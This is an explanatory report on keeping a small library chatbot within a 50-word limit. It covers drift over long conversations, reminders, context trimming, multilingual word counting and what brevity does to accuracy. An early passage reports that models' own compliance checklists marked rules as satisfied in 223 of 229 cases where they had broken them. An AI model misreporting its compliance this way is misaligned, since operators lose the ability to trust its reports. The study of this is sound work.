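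The models restated the rules with about 97% accuracy, but many of their proposals no longer complied. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of conversations in which the model ended by restating the rules correctly but stretching or breaking at least one ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the share was higher for every model. Most failures were mild. Opus classed about 91% of the non-compliant proposals as stretching a rule rather than breaking one, and a model typically kept most of the rules in its brief.

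The restatements rule out the simplest kind of forgetting, in which the rule is no longer available to the model. They don't show that the models were using the rules while they wrote, because the brief was still in the input and a model could copy it out when asked. A model can correctly answer "50 words" and then write 80, so asking Mira "What is your word limit?" is a poor test of whether the model will keep to the limit.

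Asking the model to check its own work is no better. Five of the models ended their proposals with a checklist, as instructed. In 229 cases, the checklist included a rule that the proposal had stretched or broken. The models marked the rule as satisfied in 223 of these cases and never flagged a problem.

Scores for keeping the rules fell much less when the user only typed "Continue." than when the user asked for improvements. A library reader is unlikely to ask Mira for a more novel answer, but "Can you tell me more?" puts similar pressure on a length limit. Unrelated short questions wouldn't test this, so some questions in a test conversation should ask for more detail about the previous answer.

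Kruthof tested no small models. GPT-5.4 did far better than Llama-3.3-70B with the same requests, so it would be risky to guess how a 4-billion-parameter model would do.

### Losing the rule altogether

Sometimes the length limit is no longer in the model's input at all. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take as input, and when a conversation outgrows it, the software has to remove some of the text. If it removes the oldest text first, it may start with the system prompt.

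This can't explain most of the drift in the tests above. Most models in *SEQUOR* had windows of at least 128,000 tokens, several times the length of an average conversation, although a few conversations did overflow. In one version of the test, every active rule came from the previous 15 turns, and average accuracy still fell by 27 points. The longest conversation in DriftBench filled only 6.3% of the model's window.

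Overflow is a greater danger on a cheap computer, where an operator may choose a small context window to save memory. With a 4,096-token window and 150 tokens per turn, Mira's conversation would overflow after about 27 turns. It would overflow much sooner if the software also inserted catalogue entries or a page of opening hours with each question.

In one test, Hong and colleagues used software that kept only the parts of the history most similar to the latest question. This method tends to drop a length rule, because the rule has nothing in common with a question about, for example, beekeeping. The score for following the rules fell to 1.95, compared with 5.76 when the model saw the full history. It rose to 8.18 when the software always kept the rules.

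Operators can fix this by excluding the system prompt from trimming. To check that it worked, they can save the exact text the software sends to the model late in a long test conversation and look for the prompt at the top. If replies suddenly go from short to long at about the same token count in every conversation, that is a sign the prompt has been trimmed.

### Does drift level off?

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift settles at a stable level. If it does so within a few turns, an operator could measure compliance at turn ten and assume it would stay there. In one of their tests, the system prompt told models to rewrite a passage as three bullet points, in an academic tone and in 100 to 200 words. Over eight turns, the user asked for changes that conflicted with these rules, such as adding a personal anecdote.

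Dongre and colleagues measured drift as the difference between the model's token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, using a standard measure called KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. They then looked at how the divergence $D_t$ at one turn affected the change to the next:

$$D_{t+1} - D_t = a + b\,D_t + \text{noise}.$$

When $b$ is negative, divergence tends to fall if it is above $D^* = -a/b$ and rise if it is below, with no average change at $D^*$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers found $a = 29.2$ and $b = -1.43$, which puts the stable level at 20.4. They interpret the negative $b$ as a force that pulls the model back toward this level.

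A simpler interpretation is that the divergence at each turn varies randomly around a fixed average. A lower value would then usually follow an unusually high one, and $b$ would be about −1 even with no force. The result does suggest that divergence didn't build up quickly in this test. But eight turns provide only seven changes to fit, so a slow decline over 50 turns could easily go unnoticed.

The paper also includes an example that looks relevant to Mira, but it seems to be an illustration of the theory and shouldn't count as a measurement of how small models treat word limits. In the example, Llama-3.1-8B has a limit of 100 to 130 words. Its first reply is labelled as 118 words, the next two as 170 and 160 as the user pushes for a different style, and the fourth as 125 after a reminder. These counts don't match the printed replies. The one labelled 170 words has about 35, and the one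 after the reminder includes the sentence "Reminder restores concise academic style and structure."

Other short tests also show some levelling off. When Kruthof scored Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite turn by turn, most of the drop in its score came at the second turn, and the score then stayed about the same until the fifth. In the longer tests, the decline continued. *SEQUOR* reports that it was consistent over 50 turns, and in a 28-message study by Leins and colleagues, described below, the personas kept weakening until the end.

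The results don't strictly contradict each other, because they measure different things. A model's gap to GPT-4.1 could stay constant while the model breaks its rules more and more often. Compliance is the more useful measure for an operator, and the evidence on it favours planning for continued decline. It makes sense to test Mira in conversations as long as readers' longest ones, instead of extrapolating from the first few turns.

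### What to repeat and when

A newly stated rule works about as well late in a conversation as at the start, so the obvious remedy is to repeat it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of doing so. Four models played a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day, in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, judge models rated the character's symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54.

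Without reminders, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 as the model drifted out of character. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline.

| Reminder | Slower decline | Final rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.6 |
| Two sentences pointing to the system prompt | 22–27% | 10.6–10.9 |
| The complete persona prompt | 35–38% | 12.9–13.2 |
| A correction written for the latest messages | 87% | 18.9 |

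*Results from Leins and colleagues. The ranges cover fixed and drift-triggered schedules.*

Reminding the model only after a noticeable change in its rating worked no better overall than reminding it after messages 8, 16 and 24. It didn't reduce the number of reminders either, because the ratings changed so often that the software usually sent more than three.

The effect also wore off quickly. The software included each reminder in the input for only one reply. On the fixed schedule, ratings held roughly steady across intervals with a reminder and fell by about five points across those without. A denser schedule of five reminders helped only slightly, but it still left nine of the character's 14 replies without one.

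This study measured persona drift, not length drift, and its smallest model had 35 billion parameters. The fading effect is still a good reason to attach Mira's reminder to every question. A length limit has to hold in every reply, and a reminder every eight messages would leave most replies without one.

In a second test, Dongre and colleagues had models, including smaller ones, play customers with a fixed goal. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns raised Llama-3.1-8B's average rating for staying on task from 2.8 to 3.3 out of 5, and Qwen2-7B's from 2.9 to 3.4. But reminders help some models more than others. In DriftBench, having the model review its brief again at two points reduced the share of non-compliant conversations from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93% to 92% for Llama-3.3-70B. Before relying on a reminder, an operator should compare long test conversations with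 and without it.

For Mira, a reminder such as "Answer in at most 50 words." after each question takes 8 to 10 tokens. Repeating the whole prompt takes 21 to 28, which is still small compared with a 150-token turn. Choosing between the two matters more when the persona is long. The student prompt in Leins and colleagues' study has about 165 words, or 205 to 275 tokens, while the two-sentence reminder takes about 30 tokens.

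The software can delete each reminder after the reply or leave it in the history. Leaving them all in adds at most 500 tokens over 50 turns. Deleting each one keeps the history shorter, but the software then has to recompute the cached attention values for the previous reply, because they depend on the deleted reminder. Both options add little computation, whereas rewriting the system prompt every turn would add more because the model would have to process the whole conversation again.

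The correction that worked well in the persona study can be adapted to length limits. A program can count the words in Mira's last reply and, if there were too many, add "Your last answer had 72 words. The limit is 50." to the next input. This needs only a word count, whereas Leins and colleagues needed judge models to detect the problem and another model to write the correction. Nobody in these studies tested this kind of correction on a length limit. The 87% figure may also overstate how well the persona correction worked, because the corrections targeted the same symptoms that the judges scored.

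### Shortening the history

A system can add a reminder near the question or remove text that competes with the rule. Hong and colleagues' method, REA, does the latter by treating rules and ordinary conversation differently.

Before each reply, a very small model (Qwen3-0.6B) checks whether the user's message contains a lasting instruction, such as "Keep all future answers under 200 words". If it does, the software adds the message to a fixed block at the top of the input. The software also compares the new question with each earlier exchange. It keeps closely related exchanges in full. For loosely related ones, it keeps the user's words and compresses the reply. It leaves out the rest but can bring them back for a later question.

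On a test with conversations of more than 60 turns, REA raised Mistral-7B's quality score from 6.32 to 7.36 out of 10 and cut the average response time from 27 seconds to 9. In two-turn conversations, it was slightly slower than the ordinary method and no better. It also raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.75 to 6.24 on a test with conversations of 5 to 12 turns.

The full method requires extra training so the model can read the compressed replies, which is a lot of work for one library. Mira doesn't need the part that recognizes rules, because the operator already knows which text contains them. That part was also unreliable in a test. It caught 89% of lasting instructions, but 38% of the messages it flagged weren't lasting instructions.

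A simpler version keeps the system prompt, the reader's messages and the last few replies, and drops the older replies. Some follow-up questions will then fail. If a reader asks for "the second book you mentioned" ten turns later, the model will no longer have the title. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping more replies, since Mira's are short, and by dropping only the ones that broke the limit. Hong and colleagues didn't test dropping only those replies, but it would remove the worst examples from the model's input and keep most of the conversation.

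On a public terminal, an even simpler option is for the software to start a new conversation for each reader, with only Mira's prompt in the input. A "Start again" button and an automatic reset after a few minutes without typing would keep many conversations short enough to avoid the worst of the drift. They would also stop the next reader from seeing the previous one's questions.

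## Keeping the limit in other languages

Mira's prompt asks for answers in the user's language, so a reader who types in Chinese or Turkish should also get at most 50 words. The library wrote the word limit with English in mind, and 50 words isn't the same amount of text in every language.

### What counts as a word

Chinese, Japanese and Thai writers don't put spaces between words. Suppose Mira tells a Chinese reader "图书馆周五下午5点关门" (the library closes at 5 p.m. on Friday). Splitting the text at spaces gives a count of one word, while counting characters gives 11. Segmentation software, which guesses where words begin and end, would find five or six words, depending on whether it treats "5点" as one. If the library checks replies by splitting at spaces, a very long Chinese reply from Mira could still pass.

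Other languages use spaces but pack more into each word than English does. The Turkish word "kütüphanelerimizde" means "in our libraries", so 50 Turkish words usually carry more information than 50 English ones. Vietnamese puts spaces between syllables, so a program that splits text at spaces counts "thư viện" (library) as two words.

To convert the limit, the library can take ten good English answers of about 50 words, ask a fluent speaker to translate them, and measure the translations. If the longest Chinese version has 85 characters, "at most 85 characters" allows about the same amount of information. If the limit comes from the size of the screen, the library should instead measure how much space the text takes up, because a Chinese character is about as wide as two Latin letters.

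Zhang and colleagues also changed the unit of the limit for the Chinese half of LIFEBench, and Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues (2025) replaced word limits with character limits in the Japanese prompts of *M-IFEval*. Character limits suit Chinese better than English because a token covers fewer than two Chinese characters by Qwen's estimate, and the number of tokens roughly follows the number of characters.

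Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *IndicIFEval* that limits on sentences and paragraphs may not carry over one to one between languages. Thai writers rarely mark the end of a sentence with punctuation, which makes "at most two sentences" hard to check. A sentence limit is still a reasonable choice for a library meant to produce short answers in many languages, if some variation in length is acceptable.

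### Counting with a program

A checker has to identify the language of a reply before it can choose how to count. It then needs a few fixed rules for cases such as mixed-language text. If a Chinese reply mentions *Pride and Prejudice*, counting every letter adds 17 to the total, but many word processors would count the title as three words. Either rule is fine as long as the library uses the same one to set the limit and to check the replies.

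Character counts can overstate the length of Thai and Hindi text. The Thai syllable "ที่" looks like one letter with two marks above it, but most programming languages count it as three characters. A checker that counts visible units is fairer.

Sentence counts need similar care because Hindi sentences usually end with a vertical bar (।), so a program that looks for full stops could count a five-sentence answer as one. IFEval's checking code uses a general language toolkit to find words and sentences. For *IndicIFEval*, Jayakumar and colleagues added a software library for Indian scripts to that code.

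### Tokens per word and the token cap

A token cap that suits English can cut off replies in other languages. A tokenizer's vocabulary is built from sample text, so it contains whole words from common languages but often only fragments of words from rare ones. Many tokenizers fall back on single bytes when they have no suitable fragment, so one Thai or Hindi character, which is three bytes long, can take three tokens.

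If a language averages $r$ tokens per word, a 50-word reply needs about $50r$ tokens. For English, $r$ is about 1.25 to 1.67 by Google's rule of thumb. The table shows the effect of a 100-token cap.

| Tokens per word | Tokens for 50 words | Words before a 100-token cap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 to 1.67 (English) | 63 to 83 | All 50 |
| 2 | 100 | All 50 |
| 3 | 150 | 33 |
| 4 | 200 | 25 |

The cap therefore starts to cut off compliant replies once a language averages more than two tokens per word. Readers of such a language would see Mira stop mid-sentence, which English readers would never see.

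Chinese does not necessarily need more tokens than English. An 85-character reply needs at least 43 tokens at two characters per token, and 57 at 1.5. Both are below the English figure for about the same content.

The token count also depends on the model. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, gave 20 models the same 2,430 prompts, which mixed English, Spanish and Chinese. The average prompt took 72 tokens in Gemini 2.5 Flash, 84 in Llama-3.1-8B and 109 in Llama-3.3-70B. The two Llama models share a tokenizer, so some of these differences probably come from text that the software added around the prompt.

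An operator can measure this in a few minutes by running the model's tokenizer on about 20 acceptable replies in each language, then set the cap comfortably above the longest.

### How small models score outside English

Most multilingual tests of instruction following adapt IFEval's English prompts. *IndicIFEval* has the most detailed results for small models. It covers 14 languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Urdu and Sanskrit, and tests models from under 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

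The benchmark has two parts. One contains translated IFEval prompts, of which 321 passed a human check in every language. For the other, Jayakumar and colleagues took existing texts in each language and had Gemini 2.5 write prompts to match them. These "native" prompts cover six kinds of rule, including how many sentences or paragraphs to write.

| Model | English | Hindi | 14 languages, translated | 14 languages, native |
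|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.4 | 30.5 | 25.8 | 48.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 38.0 | 26.1 | 49.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 75.1 | 60.1 | 60.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 85.0 | 66.4 | 54.3 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.2 | 74.1 | 62.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 53.6 | 38.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 88.9 | 75.9 |

*Percentage of prompts in which the model kept every rule, with loose scoring, from Jayakumar and colleagues. The English and Hindi columns use the translated set.*

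On the translated prompts, a model's English score predicts its scores in other languages poorly. Gemma 3 4B and Llama-3.1-8B have almost the same score in English but are 22 points apart on average in the other languages. Qwen3-4B is slightly better than Gemma 3 4B in English but clearly worse in Hindi. Choosing between these two is difficult for a library with many Hindi readers, because Gemma 3 4B drifted much more than Qwen3-4B in *SEQUOR*'s long conversations.

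Averages can also hide a language in which a model barely works. Gemma 3 4B scored 73.8 in Bengali but 38.0 in Odia, a language with tens of millions of speakers.

*Marco-Bench-MIF* (Zeng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested models in 30 languages, and small models again varied widely. Averaged over all 30, Gemma 2 9B kept every rule in 52% of prompts, Qwen2.5-7B in 43% and Llama-3.1-8B in 25%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the large models, did so in 74%. Llama-3.1-8B scored 71.4 in English, 55.4 in Spanish, 35.9 in Thai, 29.8 in Japanese and 16.3 in Yoruba. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

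According to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), Multi-IF (He and colleagues, 2024) expands IFEval's English prompts into multi-turn conversations and translates them into seven more languages, for a total of 4,501 conversations. These are closer to Mira's situation than single questions are. However, Zeng and colleagues criticize Multi-IF for relying on machine translation, which can lower scores in languages other than English.

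MaXIFE (Liu and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 languages with 795 prompts and about 1,700 rule templates. Jayakumar and colleagues note that MaXIFE also translates its prompts without adapting them to local culture.

### Results for length rules

Dussolle and colleagues give separate results for each kind of rule, averaged over eight models.

| Rule | Languages | Kept |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | English, French, Spanish | 82.2% |
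| Number of paragraphs | English, French, Spanish, Japanese | 80.5% |
| Number of sentences | English, French, Spanish, Japanese | 76.4% |
| Number of characters | Japanese | 89.3% |

*Results from Dussolle and colleagues.*

This is mildly encouraging for character limits in Japanese. But the score comes from only seven such prompts, with the models keeping the limit in 50 of 56 replies. Scores were slightly lower for sentence limits than for word limits, but the languages and the difficulty of the numbers also differed. The smallest open-weight model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results are only weak evidence about a model of Mira's size.

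For small models, the best evidence comes from *IndicIFEval*, which groups limits on words, sentences and paragraphs together. Averaged over all the models, Hindi scores for this group were somewhere between 11 and 16 points below English scores. Hindi had the smallest gap of the 14 languages. The group also includes minimum lengths, which are no use to Mira.

LIFEBench is the only one of these tests with limits as short as Mira's. Nearly all of its 26 models scored worse in Chinese than in English, and most wrote too much when the instructions were in Chinese. The test's units may explain part of this, so the results may overstate the problem for a 50-word limit. Mira's sentence about closing time took eight words in English and 11 characters in Chinese. At that ratio, a model that was asked for exactly 64 Chinese characters but wrote as much as it would for 64 English words would produce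 88 characters, overrunning by more than a third without being any worse at tracking length. The questions in the two languages also came mostly from different datasets, so they may not have been equally hard.

A model that overruns an exact target can still keep to an upper limit. Qwen2.5-7B broke LIFEBench's upper limit of 64 in at most five of 360 replies. Even if all five were among the 180 Chinese replies, the model kept to 64 characters in 97% of those. Qwen2.5-7B comes from a Chinese company, and a model with less Chinese training data might do much worse.

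### How much of the gap comes from the test

Some of the apparent weakness outside English comes from how researchers built the tests. In *M-IFEval*, OpenAI's o1 scored 86.7 in English and 75.7 in Japanese. But the Japanese set includes rules with no English equivalent, such as avoiding katakana, one of the Japanese scripts. The eight models followed that rule only 14% of the time. On the rules both languages share, o1 scored 84.8 in Japanese, which reduces the gap from 11 points to 2. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap fell from 11 points to 7.

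Translation causes other errors. A prompt that asks for capital letters makes no sense in Chinese, and a translated keyword may be one nobody would use in that context. Zeng and colleagues compared machine-translated prompts in five languages with versions adapted to the language and culture, and found that the machine-translated ones understated the models' accuracy by 7 to 22%.

Even careful translation leaves mistakes. When native speakers checked *IndicIFEval*'s 490 translated prompts, they accepted all of them in Malayalam and 487 in Hindi, but only 440 in Assamese. One prompt required the keywords "mom" and "mother", which became the same word in Hindi. The researchers removed or fixed such prompts. Only one person checked each language, so some errors probably remain.

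The choice of test can change which model ranks higher. Llama-3.1-8B scored 22 points below Gemma 3 4B on the translated prompts but 4 points above it on the native ones. The native prompts cover fewer kinds of rule, so the scores in the two columns aren't directly comparable, but the reversal still suggests that rejecting Llama because of its translated score might be a mistake.

None of this fully explains the gap between English and other languages. Faulty prompts should have affected all the models, but small models fell much further below their English results than GPT-5 did on the same translated prompts. For Mira, it is safest to assume that compliance will be somewhat lower in widely used languages and possibly much lower in rare ones.

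### The language of the instructions

The tests above usually change the language of the instructions and the reply together. Mira's prompt can stay in English while the answers are in Spanish, so the library needs to know whether the language of the prompt or of the reply affects how well the limit holds.

In *IFMTBench*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well models translate a text while following rules, such as using certain terms or leaving computer code unchanged. They gave the instructions for each task in seven languages but kept the source text and target language the same. The table shows scores out of 1 on tasks with one rule.

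| Model | Best instruction language | Worst | Gap as share of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.47 (English) | 0.36 (Korean) | 26.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.59 (Chinese) | 0.52 (Spanish, Korean) | about 13% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.75 (English, Chinese) | 0.71 (Japanese, Spanish, Korean) | about 5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 (English) | 0.74 (Spanish, Korean) | about 5% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.67 (Chinese) | 0.61 (French) | about 9% |
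| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.77 (English) | 0.73 (Japanese) | about 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.93 (English, Spanish) | 0.90 (French) | 3.3% |

*Results from Sun and colleagues. Shares marked "about" are calculated from rounded scores.*

For models of around 4 billion parameters or more, the instruction language makes little difference. The smallest models are much more sensitive to it, and English works best or nearly best for them. The benchmark doesn't test length rules, and it covers only seven widely used languages, so the effect could be larger for a prompt in a language like Odia.

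Zhan and colleagues independently varied the language of the instructions, the source text and the reply. They used short tasks, such as finding the final time of a meeting after several changes. A reply passed only if it had the right meaning, was in the right language and followed an explicit rule about its form.

| Language of the | English | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | 74.4% | 75.5% | 73.7% |
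| Source text | 72.9% | 75.8% | 75.0% |
| Reply | 81.9% | 71.1% | 70.6% |

*Share of replies that passed, averaged over 20 models, from Zhan and colleagues.*

The reply language matters most, but it has little effect on whether models keep rules like Mira's limit. Models followed rules about form, such as writing a single sentence or giving only the answer with no explanation, in 88.7% of English replies, 87.3% of Spanish replies and 87.8% of Chinese replies. The larger losses came from wrong meanings and from words in the wrong language.

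Strict scoring also explains part of the language loss. A Chinese reply failed if it contained "Room 327", because "Room" is English. The researchers rescored 1,800 replies from one task with a more lenient rule. The share that passed rose from 55% to 64% in Spanish but hardly changed in Chinese. A library reader may not mind an English room name, so the lenient score is probably closer to what the library cares about.

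The case closest to Mira has the instructions in one language and both the source text and the reply in another. Models then kept the rule about form 88.8% of the time, compared with 91.0% when everything was in the same language. That 2.2-point drop is small enough to justify maintaining only one prompt. However, most of the models were large, and none had a system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, the only clearly small model, had the lowest overall pass rate of the 20, at 54%.

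### Replies in the wrong language

A reply that keeps to 50 words is useless if the reader doesn't understand its language. In Zhan and colleagues' test, 97.5% of replies were in the right language when the instructions, source text and requested reply all shared one language. The share fell to 93.9% when only the instructions were in a different language, and to 86.0% when only the reply had to be in a different language.

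The last case could easily arise in the library. If the software inserts English opening hours or catalogue entries with each question, a Spanish reader's message may be the only Spanish text in the input. The library can reduce the risk by storing common information, such as opening hours, in the main languages its readers use. Book titles can stay as they are.

When Jayakumar and colleagues wrote prompts in Indian languages and asked for replies in English, models often replied in the language of the prompt instead. The test counted this as a failure, but it's what Mira should do when a reader writes in Hindi. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the Gemma models often added translations or pronunciations in brackets. These can help a reader, but they use up some of the word limit.

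The phrase "the user's language" requires the model to infer the language, which is harder when the message is very short. If readers at a terminal could choose their language with a button, the software could replace the general rule with a specific one, such as "Answer in Spanish, in at most 50 words" or "Answer in Chinese, in at most 85 characters." The library could then also set the right unit for each language, which a single prompt can do only with a list of exceptions.

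### Whether to translate the prompt

English is the sensible starting point for a small model's system prompt. It was among the best instruction languages for every small Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 model in *IFMTBench*, and the people who maintain the prompt can probably read it. A single English version also makes it easier to change a rule everywhere at once.

A translated prompt is worth testing for a language that many readers use, since models did slightly better in Zhan and colleagues' test when all the languages matched. A fluent speaker should check the translation, because a small mistake can change the rule, for example from a maximum ("at most 50 words") to a target ("about 50 words").

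Thinking mode can also help. In Jayakumar and colleagues' tests, it raised Qwen3 models' scores by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap between English and the Indian languages, except in the 0.6B model, where the gap hardly changed. It may help in English too. With thinking off, Qwen3.5-4B scored 81.2 on IFEval and 27.3 on IFBench in Sun and colleagues' tests, well below Qwen's own scores of 89.8 and 59.2, though other differences in settings may explain part of that. The library could turn thinking on only for the languages in which Mira often breaks the limit without it.

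To compare these options, the library can translate the same 30 questions into each of its main languages and record the length and language of every reply. If every version of the prompt gives poor results in a language, switching models may be the only way to improve them, and the best model for English readers may not be the best for readers of other languages.

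## What short answers do to accuracy

A reply can be in the right language, stay within 50 words and still be wrong. A length limit makes some errors more likely because it leaves little room to correct a mistake in the question or add a warning. It can also stop a model from writing out the reasoning it needs to reach the right answer. But a shorter answer contains fewer claims that could be false.

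### Questions with a false premise

Suppose a reader asks Mira who gave the library its Shakespeare First Folio, and the library has never owned one. The shortest plausible reply is a name, but a correct reply has to say that the library never had a First Folio.

In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) tested questions like this and put the request for brevity in the system prompt, where Mira's limit is. They took false stories from satirical websites and joke posts in English, French and Spanish, and turned them into serious-sounding questions. Each of 17 models answered about 430 questions with a neutral prompt and about 446 with a prompt that asked for a short answer. The short-answer prompts had four wordings, such as "in a concise manner" and "in a few words", and none set a numeric limit. A reply passed if it didn't present the false story as fact.

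Asking for brevity significantly lowered the pass rate in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 84% to 64%, and GPT-4o from 74% to 63%.

| Developer | Significant drop | No significant drop |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet | |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick | Llama 3.3 70B |
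| Mistral | Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 | |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 0324 | DeepSeek V3 |
| xAI | Grok 2 | |
| Alibaba | | Qwen 2.5 Max |

*Results from Le Jeune and colleagues.*

The models in the right-hand column may still have lost some accuracy, because a test of this size could easily miss a drop of five points. A model that already treats most of the false stories as true also has less accuracy to lose. Of the two smallest open-weight models, Mistral Small 3.1 (24 billion parameters) showed a drop and Gemma 3 (27 billion) didn't, so it's hard to predict whether a 4-billion-parameter model would lose accuracy.

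Three judge models voted on each reply. Judge models tend to rate long answers higher, which could have made the brief replies look worse than they were. To check for this, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed 50 verdicts on replies with a brevity instruction and 50 on replies without one, and found three errors in each group. If this bias explained all of a 20-point drop, about ten of the 50 verdicts on brief replies should have been wrong. Finding only three makes that very unlikely, but the sample was too small to rule out that the bias accounts for a few of the points.

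Giskard, the company behind the benchmark, blames the lack of space. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) argues that a short reply has no room to point out the false premise, explain the error and give the right facts. This can't be the full explanation, because a reply also passed if the model only said it didn't know of any such event, and "I'm not aware of any such plan" is only seven words. Another possibility is that "in a few words" suggests the user expects a name or a date, so the model supplies one. In that case, Mira's 50-word limit should reduce accuracy less than "in a few words" does, though the study didn't test a numeric limit.

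### No room for working

A model does about the same amount of computation for each token, but it can build on what it has already written. Suppose someone borrowed a library book on 20 March for three weeks and then renewed it for two more. Once the model has written "Three weeks from 20 March is 10 April", it only has to add two weeks to get 24 April. If the reply opens with the due date, the model has to do both steps before it writes anything.

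In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how models perform when they have to answer without working through the problem first. They switched off thinking mode in models that included Qwen3-4B and asked yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and maths problems with open-ended answers. One version of the prompt told the models to answer without any reasoning. In another version, the software began the reply with "The answer is", so the model had to answer straight away.

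| Type of question | No extra instruction | Told not to reason | Reply starts with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9% | 83.9% | 74.7% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7% | 72.7% | 59.9% |
| Open-ended maths | 83.8% | 71.6% | 32.8% |

*Accuracy averaged over three Qwen3 models (4 to 235 billion parameters) and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The middle column is calculated from differences that Lei and colleagues report.*

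The instruction lowered accuracy less than the forced opening did, partly because the models often ignored it. Across the study, 62% of replies to the maths problems still contained visible reasoning when the models were told to leave it out. The last column is closer to how much accuracy the models lose without any working, although it's a harsh measure because only the first answer counted, even if the model corrected itself later.

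A 50-word limit is much milder than either of these, since it leaves room for a step or two of reasoning. Most library questions also need a fact rather than a calculation. For the exceptions, the prompt can include a rule such as "For due dates and fines, show the calculation before the result." Mira could then reply in 21 words: "Three weeks from 20 March is 10 April. Your renewal adds two weeks, so the book is due on 24 April."

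### When a shorter answer is more accurate

Every extra sentence is another chance to get something wrong. If each claim in an answer has a 97% chance of being true, and errors are independent, the chances that an answer with 3 claims and one with 12 claims are entirely correct are

$$0.97^{3} \approx 0.91 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.97^{12} \approx 0.69.$$

Phare includes an example of harmful elaboration. When asked which country would send elite units to France after an election, a model invented a secret Italian plan, including a code name and an agreement between the two countries' leaders.

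*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) makes the boldest claim for brevity. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks covering maths, science, common sense and reading. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than models with at least 70 billion.

He then gave those 115 problems to three small models (up to 3 billion parameters) and four large ones (32 to 405 billion), using three kinds of prompt. The ordinary prompt set no length limit for most problems. The brief prompt limited maths answers to under 50 words, reading answers to ten words, and multiple-choice answers to a letter plus one sentence. In the third prompt, he asked for the answer alone.

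| Prompt | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

*Accuracy on the 115 problems, from Hakim. The small models' scores in the last two rows are calculated from differences he reports.*

With the brief prompt, the large models gained 26.3 points and the small ones lost 3.1. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors when their reasoning runs too long, and that a length limit reveals abilities they already had.

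The way Hakim chose the problems weakens this conclusion. He picked them because large models had done badly on them, but some of those failures were probably accidents of the wording that any new prompt might undo. On the problems he classes as normal, large models averaged 78.7% and small ones 68.2%. If accidents explained the original results, a new prompt should raise the large models' scores and lower the small ones', and this is what happened. Hakim could have separated this effect from that of brevity by testing the brief prompt on all 1,485 problems, or by rewording the ordinary prompt without adding a limit. He does call his estimate of how far the gap narrowed an upper bound, because the large models he chose had struggled more than large models in general.

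The brief prompts changed more than the length. In the multiple-choice tests, the ordinary prompt gave only the question and the word "Answer:", whereas the brief prompt asked for a letter. The scoring program marked a reply wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so the large models may have gained partly because the brief prompt specified the answer format.

The pattern across benchmarks fits this explanation. The gap between small and large models shrank by 34 to 53 points on the three multiple-choice benchmarks and by 21 points on maths. It didn't shrink on the reading benchmark, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No". Hakim's own explanation is that reading questions need more elaboration.

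The results for small models matter most for Mira but are the hardest to interpret. The paper's two lists of models differ, so it's unclear whether the smallest had 0.5 or 2 billion parameters. The brief prompt cut the large models' replies by 60% but the small models' by only 15%. The small models may not have ignored the instruction, since their replies were already shorter (127 tokens on average, compared with 202) and they had less to cut. But a 15% cut still left about 108 tokens, or roughly 65 to 86 words, more than any of the brief prompts allowed. Either the small models often exceeded the limit or a few very long replies raised the average.

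The loss of 3.1 points therefore comes from replies that were only slightly shorter, and it doesn't show how much accuracy a small model loses by keeping to 50 words. With the answer-only prompt, the small models lost about 15 points. The choice of problems probably exaggerated that drop too, but it agrees with the evidence from Lei and colleagues that models need some space to write out their working. There is no good evidence here that a length limit makes a small model more accurate.

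### Thinking before a short reply

In thinking mode, a model can reason privately and then give a short answer, so a length limit should reduce accuracy much less on questions that need several steps. Tests of small models support this on hard problems. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) reports that thinking substantially raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, while nearly tripling the length of its output.

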